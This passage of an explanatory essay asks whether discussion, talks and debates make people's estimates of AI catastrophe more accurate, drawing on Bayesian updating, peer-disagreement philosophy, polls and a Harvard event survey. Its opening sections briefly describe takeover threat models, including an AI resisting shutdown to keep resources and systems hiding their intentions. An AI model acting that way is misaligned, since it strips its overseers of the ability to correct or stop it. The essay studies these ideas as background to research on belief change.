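# Does conversation improve people's beliefs about AI catastrophe?

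## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The worry has since spread well beyond specialists, and people who discuss it with friends, colleagues and opponents often come away with a different estimate of the danger. The question is whether their new estimates are closer to what the evidence supports, or only closer to the views of the people they talked to.

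### The claim

In an AI catastrophe, AI causes a very large loss of life, human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between the most extreme outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Extinction means that no living human remains. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may survive and even live comfortably, but they lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it.

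Fears about AI catastrophe fall roughly into two groups. People might use powerful AI to do enormous harm, for instance to make a lethal pathogen, or they might lose control of the AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it harmfully. People would also have to deploy them in settings where they could act on that tendency, for example with access to energy grids or cloud computing.

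An AI system could threaten people without hating them. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system may complete its task more reliably if it has more resources and nobody interrupts it, which could be enough to bring it into conflict with the people trying to switch it off. Whether a given system would behave that way depends on its objective and the constraints around it. A catastrophe could also happen slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how the spread of AI could weaken whatever now keeps large social systems in line with human interests, without any sharp jump in what the technology can do.

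Many experts reject one step or another of the claim. Some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Another argument is that AI makes people safer, because humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and advanced AI could neutralise such threats. On this view, AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records five speakers who argued along these lines.

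### Putting a number on it

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, for example 5% that AI causes human extinction by 2100. People in the AI industry call their credence in catastrophe their "p(doom)", and their figures vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, also thinks any figure is a wild guess, but considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

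This spread exists partly because people define "doom" differently. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The time period also matters. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, gave a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, which is much more alarming than 10% by the end of the century.

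Pollsters more often ask the public about worry than about probability. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults how concerned they were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. The pollster's own release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), reports that 25% had little or no concern. It also reports that 52% worried mainly about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% mainly about AI agents doing harm on their own.

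Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems fair, but it is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1% could consistently answer "very concerned", given what is at stake. A poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier came closer to measuring how likely people think the risk is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and that only 6% of the voters polled named AI as one of their two top issues. Many people seem to hold a very grave opinion rather loosely, so it may not take much to change it.

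### Why people work it out in company

People get their views on AI risk from both reading and talking, and it would be hard to say how much comes from each. But a person working alone has less to go on here than on most subjects. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Anyone who relies on a comparison instead, such as nuclear weapons or the fate of other species once humans arrived, has to argue that it fits.

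The arguments also have many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one illustrative route to extinction or collapse as a chain: a hazardous use or behaviour of AI has real-world effects, these spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe results, preservation and recovery also fail, and the outcome is permanent. They stress that each link needs its own argument and that evidence for one link is not evidence for the whole chain.

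The chain has six transitions. Suppose a person accepts the hazardous starting point and gives each transition a 60% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If she raises each transition to 80%, it becomes 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A moderate change at each step has made her estimate of catastrophe more than five times as high. Sienicki and Sienicki put no probability on extinction, and they warn that steps may overlap and that other routes exist, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the estimate is. Few people will check such a chain by themselves. They ask someone who has spent longer on it, raise an objection, hear a reply, and adjust their estimate.

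Experience does not correct beliefs about AI catastrophe, at least not soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 cannot be checked yet. For now, the feedback people get on their estimates comes from other people.

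### An engineer and her discussion group

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She joins a weekly group that discusses the risks of AI, and a year later she says 30%.

Perhaps she learned something. She had assumed that a dangerous machine would have to be malicious, and found out that the argument does not depend on malice. She brought two objections to the group, and neither held up. She followed AI news more closely and thought harder about each step of the argument.

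Or perhaps she absorbed the group's norm. The people she came to like gave figures between 20% and 50%, and 5% began to sound uninformed. Her estimate drifted up without her ever deciding to agree with them, and the arguments she now gives for it are the ones she heard most often. In either case she ends at 30% and would probably explain the change by citing the arguments.

Paul changes his mind in the opposite direction from Ruth. He starts at 30% and takes a job where his colleagues treat talk of extinction as science fiction. After a year he says 5%. He may have learned how often AI products fail at dull tasks and how many people and permissions stand between a model and anything dangerous. He may also have grown tired of disagreeing with his colleagues. An observer who calls Ruth's change conformity and Paul's good sense, or the reverse, is judging by the direction of the change, which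 is no guide unless the observer already knows the right answer.

The beliefs of whole populations can diverge in a similar way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. In the latest poll, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same years of AI development, but liberals may have followed different news, weighed the same news differently, or come to expect this worry of one another. We can't tell which from the percentages alone.

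### Why nobody can look up who was right

The usual way to check whether Ruth's judgement improved is to measure her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If she is well calibrated, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Measuring this takes many forecasts. If Ruth were forecasting twenty separate but similar events, 5% would imply that about one would happen, and 30% about six. If none happened, that would be strong evidence against the 30% figure. The chance of that result is 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand, if 30% is right, and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if 5% is right.

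AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single event that will either happen or not, so its "frequency" will be 100% or zero, which matches neither of her estimates. Her first estimate gave a safe century a 95% chance and her second gave it 70%, so a safe century would favour the first by a ratio of about 1.4, which is some evidence but far from conclusive. A catastrophe would favour the second by 30 to 5, though if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make the comparison. Neither kind of score can be calculated until a catastrophe happens or 2100 arrives.

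Ruth could instead look for people whose judgement she has reason to trust, and both superforecasters and domain experts have some claim to that trust. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a year or two. A domain expert is someone whom researchers choose for knowledge of the subject, which here mostly means AI or AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, credits both with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Superforecasters, however, have shown calibration only over short horizons, and skill at questions about next year may not carry over to questions about 2100. Experts know the technology or the arguments in detail, but people who already think AI is dangerous are presumably more likely to make a career of studying the danger. The experts are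 also more pessimistic about AI than the superforecasters, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which four months of discussion did little to move either group.

### Two kinds of influence

Psychologists have names for the two readings of Ruth's year. Informational influence is when people change their view because others seem to know something. Normative influence is when they change their view, or what they say, to be accepted by others. The distinction goes back to *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955), which observed that the two commonly occur together but can occur separately. A person can say things she disbelieves because they match what others believe, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with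 him. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* adds that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion.

Informational influence can still mislead people. If eight members of Ruth's group each reached 30% by separate work, she can learn a good deal from their agreement, but if seven of them took the figure from the eighth, she learns roughly what one person thinks. She would be responding to information in both cases, but in the second she would be counting one person's judgment eight times.

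Deutsch and Gerard expected people to be more open to both kinds of influence when they are less certain of their own judgement, and almost everyone is uncertain about AI catastrophe. They also expected people to take less information from others when they are unsure whether those others judge correctly, though they had no data on this. If that is right, Ruth will probably give little weight to a room full of people who admit they are guessing. She may give too much weight to people who are guessing just as much but state their numbers with confidence.

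Both readings of her year can therefore be partly true. Suppose the arguments she met would have taken her from 5% to 12% if she had read them alone, trust in the better-informed members took her to 20%, and she adds the last ten points when she speaks on group evenings but would not bet on them. These figures, like Ruth, are invented. A real person in her position may be unable to tell which part of her 30% came from where, so only a formal test of belief change could possibly recover such a breakdown.

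## What would make a change of mind about AI catastrophe sound?

A change of mind can be good because the new belief is more accurate, or because the person reached it by a good process. Sometimes one comes without the other. If a friend's bad argument moves Ruth to 30%, and that happens to be close to what the best evidence supports, her belief has improved by luck. A juror who gives sensible weight to an honest but mistaken witness may reason well and still convict an innocent man.

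Nobody can yet check estimates of catastrophe by 2100 against what happens, so we have to judge Ruth's change of mind mainly by how she reached it. It was sound if she changed her mind in proportion to the strength of the evidence or arguments, and if merely being around different people would not have changed it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives "in proportion" an exact meaning. A person converts her credence into odds and multiplies them by a ratio, the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To move from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 30% (odds of 3 to 7), Ruth needs a ratio of about 8. Whatever she learned during her year must be about eight times as probable if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. A rise to 12% would need a ratio of only 2.6.

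Conversation mostly supplies weak evidence, such as an anecdote or a colleague's passing remark, and people seem to handle weak evidence badly. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Small overreactions add up. Suppose Ruth hears ten independent remarks, each 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Together they should raise her probability of catastrophe from 5% to 12%. If she treats each remark as 1.23 times as likely, she ends at about 29%.

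### Why a rational credence does not drift

Ruth is about to hear a speaker on AI risk. Let H stand for catastrophe and E for the speaker making a strong case. Either E happens or it does not, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the credence Ruth should have after hearing a strong case, and P(H | not E) is the credence she should have after hearing a weak one. The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the credences she might have after the talk, weighted by how likely each is, and it equals her credence before the talk. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If Ruth expects the talk to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

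Suppose six people start at 5% and each goes to a different talk. Under the rule, one of them can reach 30% if the other five fall to 0, because the average is still 5%. If the others fall only to 3%, which is more realistic, at most about one person in fourteen can reach 30%. A series of talks that moves most of its listeners from 5% to 30% is very hard to reconcile with the rule.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. Joe Carlsmith gives a simple case in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. The 99% chance of rising one point is balanced by the 1% chance of falling 99 points.

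He also describes a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and expects to see a sign a mile downstream if there is no waterfall. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so his credence in dying is 8%. Most likely no sign will appear, and his credence will rise to 10%. People who think that very advanced AI is likely but would probably turn out fine are in a similar position. They can reasonably expect to grow more worried for a while, but only slightly. The missing sign would not justify a jump from 8% to 50%.

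For larger rises, Carlsmith says that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that her credence will ever multiply by x. At 5%, Ruth should have thought it at most 50% likely that she would ever reach 10%, and at most one in six that she would ever reach 30%. The same limit applies to credence in survival. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 10% chance to ever falling to 90%, because her credence in survival would have to rise tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

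Carlsmith applied this to himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by then, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if it did arrive. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened when he saw such AI than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He grants that he may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but he may also simply have been wrong the first time. In that case, he thinks it is better to say "oops" than to keep the old number for consistency.

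An ideal reasoner has already thought through every argument, so only new evidence about the world can change her mind. Ruth had not, so a new argument could reasonably change hers. If nearly everyone who hears the case for catastrophe raises their estimate of its probability, they may be yielding to a skilful speaker, or they may have started too low because they had never thought about it. Such a predictable shift is a sign of a mistake, either in the estimates before the talk or in those after it.

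Predictions about how someone's mind will change also depend on who is predicting. *Information Validates the Prior*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves that when Anne and Bob start from different views, Anne will, under certain conditions, expect better information to bring Bob closer to what she already believes. Ruth's worried friends will therefore expect her estimate of the risk to rise as she learns more, and Paul's sceptical colleagues will expect his to fall, without either group meaning it as criticism.

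In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst rejects the ban on drift for the many cases where evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is not obvious. He argues that a rational person can then foresee which way her opinion will shift. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* lists discussion with like-minded people as one process in which this happens. Arguments about AI catastrophe are surely ambiguous in this sense. If Dorst is right, a group whose newcomers predictably come to think catastrophe more likely is not necessarily irrational. The drift would still be a reason to look closer, because one-sided persuasion would produce it too.

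### Measuring how much people change their minds

Average drift doesn't reveal some kinds of bad reasoning. Someone who adopts the view of whoever spoke last may raise her estimate from 5% to 30% and lower it again several times, ending where she started. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that detects this pattern. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer or what evidence she saw, so it suits a subject where nobody knows the answer.

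They measure movement by squaring each change of credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In other words, people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting surer. In the case where one person in six rises from 5% to 30% and the rest fall to 0, the figures are:

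| | Rises to 30% | Falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty before | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Uncertainty after | 0.2100 | 0 |
| Fall in uncertainty | −0.1625 | 0.0475 |
| Movement minus fall | 0.225 | −0.045 |

The person whose estimate rises has become less certain, so she has a large excess of movement, 0.225. Each of the five whose estimates fall to 0 has a small deficit, 0.045. The average excess is zero, as it should be: (0.225 − 5 × 0.045)/6 = 0. If three estimates had risen and three had fallen to 0, the average excess would have been 0.09.

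If p is the old credence and q the new one, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational person's q equals p on average, so the expression averages zero. The test can't detect any error at p = 50%, because the first bracket is zero however far the person moves. Above 50%, it counts an upward drift as too little movement instead of too much. The test actually detects a tendency to move back toward 50%, and for drift in one direction Augenblick and Rabin expect a plain comparison of averages to work better.

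In principle, it is easy to detect irrationality in the person who swung back and forth. Four moves of 25 points, ending back at 5%, give a movement of 0.25 with no fall in uncertainty. But even rational people sometimes meet a run of contradictory evidence, so one person's history proves little unless it is extreme. By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, someone who starts at 5% has to accumulate a movement of 0.95 before an observer can reject rationality with 95% confidence, which would take sixteen swings of 25 points.

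The answer is clearer in large samples, where practised forecasters change their minds somewhat too much on ordinary questions. Augenblick and Rabin studied 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made between 2011 and 2014 about 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Those who moved too much in one half of a year tended to do so in the other, so the tendency looks like a lasting trait. Careless reporting can produce some excess movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it.

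A similar verdict on a discussion group about AI would be much harder to reach, because its members follow the same news. Suppose all six people are following one story. They agree that there is a one-in-six chance of a result that would take them to 30%, and that otherwise they will fall to 0. The one-in-six result happens, and all six rise to 30%. Their average excess is 0.225, though none of them has made a mistake. Six people reacting to one event count as roughly one observation, which is why Augenblick and Rabin allowed for links between forecasts of the same event when they calculated their margins of error. They had 291 events, but AI catastrophe is one topic, so a single dramatic year of AI news can't show that everyone who became more worried during it was wrong to do so.

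### How much another person's estimate should count

Shared news is one good reason for a group's estimates to move together. Another is that its members learn from each other's estimates. The classic result on this is by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's probability before they see their private evidence, and a posterior is their probability afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

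The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what the two people commonly know. Ruth's posterior is the same number, a, in every one of them, whatever she privately saw, so averaging over them gives her a. Her friend's posterior is b in every one, so averaging over the same situations gives him b. They started with the same prior, so they are calculating the same average, and a must equal b.

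Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias nobody knows, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep announcing and revising their numbers, which the theorem implies will eventually match.

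In this setting, the evidence requires people to move toward each other's opinions. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, describe someone's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But two people who disagree shouldn't always settle on the midpoint. If Ruth has seen one toss, a tail, her estimate is 33%. A friend who has seen four heads is at 83%. Their combined tosses support 71%, well above the midpoint of 58%. The right answer can even lie outside the range of their opinions. Two people who have each seen two heads both say 75%, and when they pool their tosses they should both say 83%. So a group of worried people that becomes more worried by talking may be doing nothing wrong, as long as its members had separate evidence.

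The conditions are hard to meet, because real people may start from different priors or doubt each other's honesty or reasoning. Aumann noted that people who respect one another "nevertheless disagree heartily", and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, single out the assumption of identical priors as problematic. They add that people often still disagree about whether to go ahead with a project after they have all been thoroughly briefed and had a chance to deliberate. Forecasters who spent months exchanging views on the risk of extinction from AI did not converge either. Whether people end up agreeing is therefore poor evidence of whether they have been stubborn or rational.

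Philosophers have asked what two people should do in a less ideal case, when they have the same evidence and seem equally good at judging it, but still disagree. They call such people epistemic peers. For example, two friends might each divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. On the equal weight view, each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as her own. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) describes this as moving halfway, which would put Ruth at 17.5% after meeting one peer who says 30%.

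Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends equal weight by considering what would follow if Ruth could favour her own answer whenever she and a peer differed. She could go through a long list of their disagreements, conclude that the peer had made most of the mistakes, and decide that she was the better judge, all without checking any of the answers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, holds that people respond imperfectly to their evidence and that being rational includes taking this into account. A peer's disagreement is a sign that one of the two has made a mistake, and neither can assume it was the other.

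Kelly objects to the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. On his alternative, the Total Evidence View, what a person should believe depends on all her evidence, including the original facts and arguments and the news that a peer disagrees. If Ruth judged the arguments correctly and her friend did not, the arguments support her answer, and she may be entitled to give it extra weight. But her friend would also claim to have judged them correctly. Cohen replies in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* that something close to equal weight has to be correct. Weatherson adds that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it should become less confident in it.

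For AI catastrophe, the choice between these views may matter less than the choice of peers. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 5% and regards seven worried members of her group as peers. If they all say 30% and she weighs everyone equally, including herself, she moves to about 27%. If her seven peers had said 5%, she would have stayed at 5%. But she already knew that informed people disagree about AI, and changing discussion groups does not change what informed people as a whole believe. If she wants to defer to peers, she should consider the whole range of them, including those she never meets. She also has to ask how many of the seven reached 30% independently.

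Elga denied that giving equal weight to the opinions of one's peers would force people to suspend judgement on nearly everything interesting. That seems reasonable here too. Someone who accepts one step of the case for catastrophe and someone who rejects it usually disagree on many related matters, so each may have good grounds for doubting that the other is a peer. But this reasoning also lets both of them dismiss anyone who disagrees with them often enough.

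### When one side chooses the arguments

Arguments have the same problem as peers, because somebody selects the ones Ruth hears. Suppose there are ten independent considerations about AI catastrophe. Five favour it by 2 to 1 and five count against it by 2 to 1, so they cancel out and leave her at 5%. If a speaker presents only the five alarming ones, and Ruth takes them for a fair sample, she multiplies her odds by 2⁵, or 32, and reaches 63%. If she hears only the five reassuring ones and makes the same mistake, she falls below 0.2%. She could check every argument carefully, find nothing wrong, and still be badly misled.

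Yudkowsky retells an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. At the trials, a bad life counted as proof that the accused was a witch, and so did a good life, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it plausible, but Spee could see that no behaviour would have counted in the accused's favour.

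In a discussion of AI, it also helps to ask what the speaker would have said if the news had been different. If a worried speaker treats a dangerous incident as proof of danger, and a quiet year as proof that the systems are hiding their intentions, neither comment should change anyone's mind much. The same is true of a sceptic who dismisses every advance as a trick and takes every failure as proof that AI is hopeless. Someone who would never mention the other side can still make a true argument. Ruth can learn from such a person that dangerous AI need not be malicious, but she can't judge the strength of the case by the number of arguments she has heard.

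Someone who cannot find a flaw in an argument may still be right not to accept it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2019) recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had seemed practically proven were false. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

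His reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field convince Ruth as often as true ones do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 5% after being convinced. If true arguments convince her 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and she should move to about 7%. She could justify moving to 30% simply because an argument convinced her only if true arguments were about eight times as likely to convince her as false ones. Few people can tell true arguments from false ones that well on a subject with so many uncertain steps.

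Alexander acknowledges that this defence has a drawback. People who never develop it are more likely to fall for bad ideas, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He uses it mainly against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. It works less well for AI than for ancient history, because there is no settled expert view on AI to fall back on. A person who uses it only against conclusions she dislikes will keep whatever opinion she started with. Paul's colleagues might call their refusal to discuss extinction good sense, but if no argument could change their minds, their confidence is weak evidence about AI.

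### Four tests

The most direct sign of a sound change that researchers can observe is **no predictable drift**. Before a talk or discussion, people should not be able to predict whether it will raise or lower estimates on average. Researchers can compare average estimates before and after, and if they collect repeated estimates, they can also apply Augenblick and Rabin's measure. One event or group is not enough for a verdict, and any drift may be due to poor first estimates as much as to undue influence.

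A sound change of mind also **depends on the quality of the arguments, not on the opinions of the group**. Ideally, researchers would test this by giving the same arguments to worried and sceptical groups, and strong and weak arguments to similar groups. If the group makes a large difference and the strength of the argument makes hardly any, the changes are unsound. Some influence from the group is legitimate, because other people's opinions can carry information. Researchers can therefore make the comparison fairest by assigning people to groups at random and telling them so, which leaves participants little reason to think their own group is better informed than the other.

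Another sign of a sound change is that it **persists in private and after a delay**. If Ruth says 30% in front of her friends and 20% on an anonymous form, the extra ten points were probably for her friends' benefit. Carlsmith reports that his own worry changes from day to day, and passes on a suggestion by the researcher Katja Grace that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. A vivid conversation could bring one part forward for an evening, so it helps to ask again later. Persistence is still weak evidence of soundness, because people can hold on to a mistake for years or forget a good argument.

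Only one of the four, **better forecasts on nearby questions that do resolve**, concerns accuracy. Someone who understands AI better should do better on questions about the next year or two, such as how capable AI systems will become, how often they will act against instructions, or how much harm people will do with them. Researchers would need many such questions, and a comparison group that followed the same news without the conversations. Even then, good forecasts would support only the early steps of the argument. Ruth could predict accurately what AI systems will do next year and still be wrong about whether people would fail to stop a dangerous one.

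## How far do interviews, talks and debates about AI risk move people?

Researchers and debate organisers have asked people several times for their views on AI risk before and after hearing arguments about it. Most people who gave estimates twice did not change them. Those who did mostly moved in the direction of the arguments they had heard.

### A talk that left its audience more worried

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked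 questions for another 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave attendees an anonymous survey before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

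The median rose from 50% to 70%, but attendees chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. A few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points.

The event does poorly on the first test of sound belief change, which is that the average belief shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Anyone who had read the book's title could have guessed which way it would go. The size of the rise, from 50.5% to 56.9%, could be justified. It takes evidence only 1.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and an hour of argument could easily supply that.

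Kestin and Soares calculate that the result is 3,734 times as likely if people tend to move up as often as they did that evening as it is if rises and falls are equally likely. That practically rules out chance as the reason more people in the room went up than down. But all 89 people heard the same talk, so the result can't show that talks like this one usually have the same effect. If Soares argued better than they had expected, they could all have been right to become more worried.

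People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, so people who already knew the case for danger were about as worried as those who didn't. After the talk, newcomers were more worried than the others, and it's not clear why they would be if the talk had simply taught them what the others already knew. An argument may seem stronger on the night someone first hears it than after they've had time to look for its flaws. Or perhaps the well-read attendees had made up their minds long ago and were no longer really listening.

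These groups are small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Attendees rated their own familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have affected how much they thought they had known before it.

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. It probably is, but a fluent speaker with a bad argument can also make people more confident, so we can't tell from this whether the updates were sound.

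The event can't show whether people responded to the arguments or to the company they were in, which is the second test, because there was no comparison evening with a sceptical speaker, or with the same speaker and a weaker case. The survey's anonymity helps a little with the third test, whether changes in belief persist in private and after a delay. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may still have felt pressure to report a higher risk after such a talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

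The audience had also chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk did not impress them, the true average rise was smaller than six points. The speaker and the moderator reported the result themselves, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the study.

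### How soft the numbers are

The audience's starting average of about 50% is far higher than that of AI researchers who answered an almost identical question in 2023, whose average was 16.2% and median 5%. The researchers' question did not include the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded. The audience was unusually worried, but part of the gap may come from the way people answer such questions.

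The Forecasting Research Institute got far lower estimates of extinction risk when it changed how it asked for them. It first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of a person dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a random newborn becoming president of the United States. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

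The second estimate of the risk of human extinction was 750,000 times lower than the first, though nobody had offered a new argument about it. Both ways of asking may skew the answers, so the low estimate doesn't show that the public is unworried. People who have just read about lightning and future presidents have rare events in mind, which may lower their answers. A percentage scale may raise them, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely will probably write 1 or 2 rather than 0.00001. Still, someone with a settled view that the risk is 2% would have answered "1 in 50" the second time.

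AI researchers' views seem steadier, though they have not been tested in the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which each participant got one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that future AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Another asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third asked about the same outcome within 100 years. The median answer to each question in 2023 was either 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

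But all three questions asked for a probability without giving a list of rare events to compare it with. The answers were also inconsistent. The median was 5% for the broadest question and 10% for at least one of the narrower ones, yet an AI catastrophe of one particular kind, or within one particular century, can't be more likely than one of any kind at any time. Different researchers answered each question, which could explain some of the difference, but they were not reporting carefully calculated figures.

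Even the way people enter a number matters. AI Impacts also ran four informal polls of about 570 members of the American public in total. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read a short argument, and estimated it again. Some typed a number, some used a slider and others clicked a range.

People who clicked on a range gave substantially lower first answers than people who used a slider. One of the pollsters suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer feel more acceptable. People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. Someone who hasn't changed her mind can slide to 22% the first time and 25% the second, and the pollster will count her as slightly more worried.

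Before-and-after studies still have some value. The Harvard audience answered the same question in the same format twice, so the format can't explain why their average rose. But if people have no particular number in mind, they may choose one that matches how worried they feel. A six-point rise might then mean that the talk frightened people rather than that they had recalculated the odds.

### Hearing one side or both

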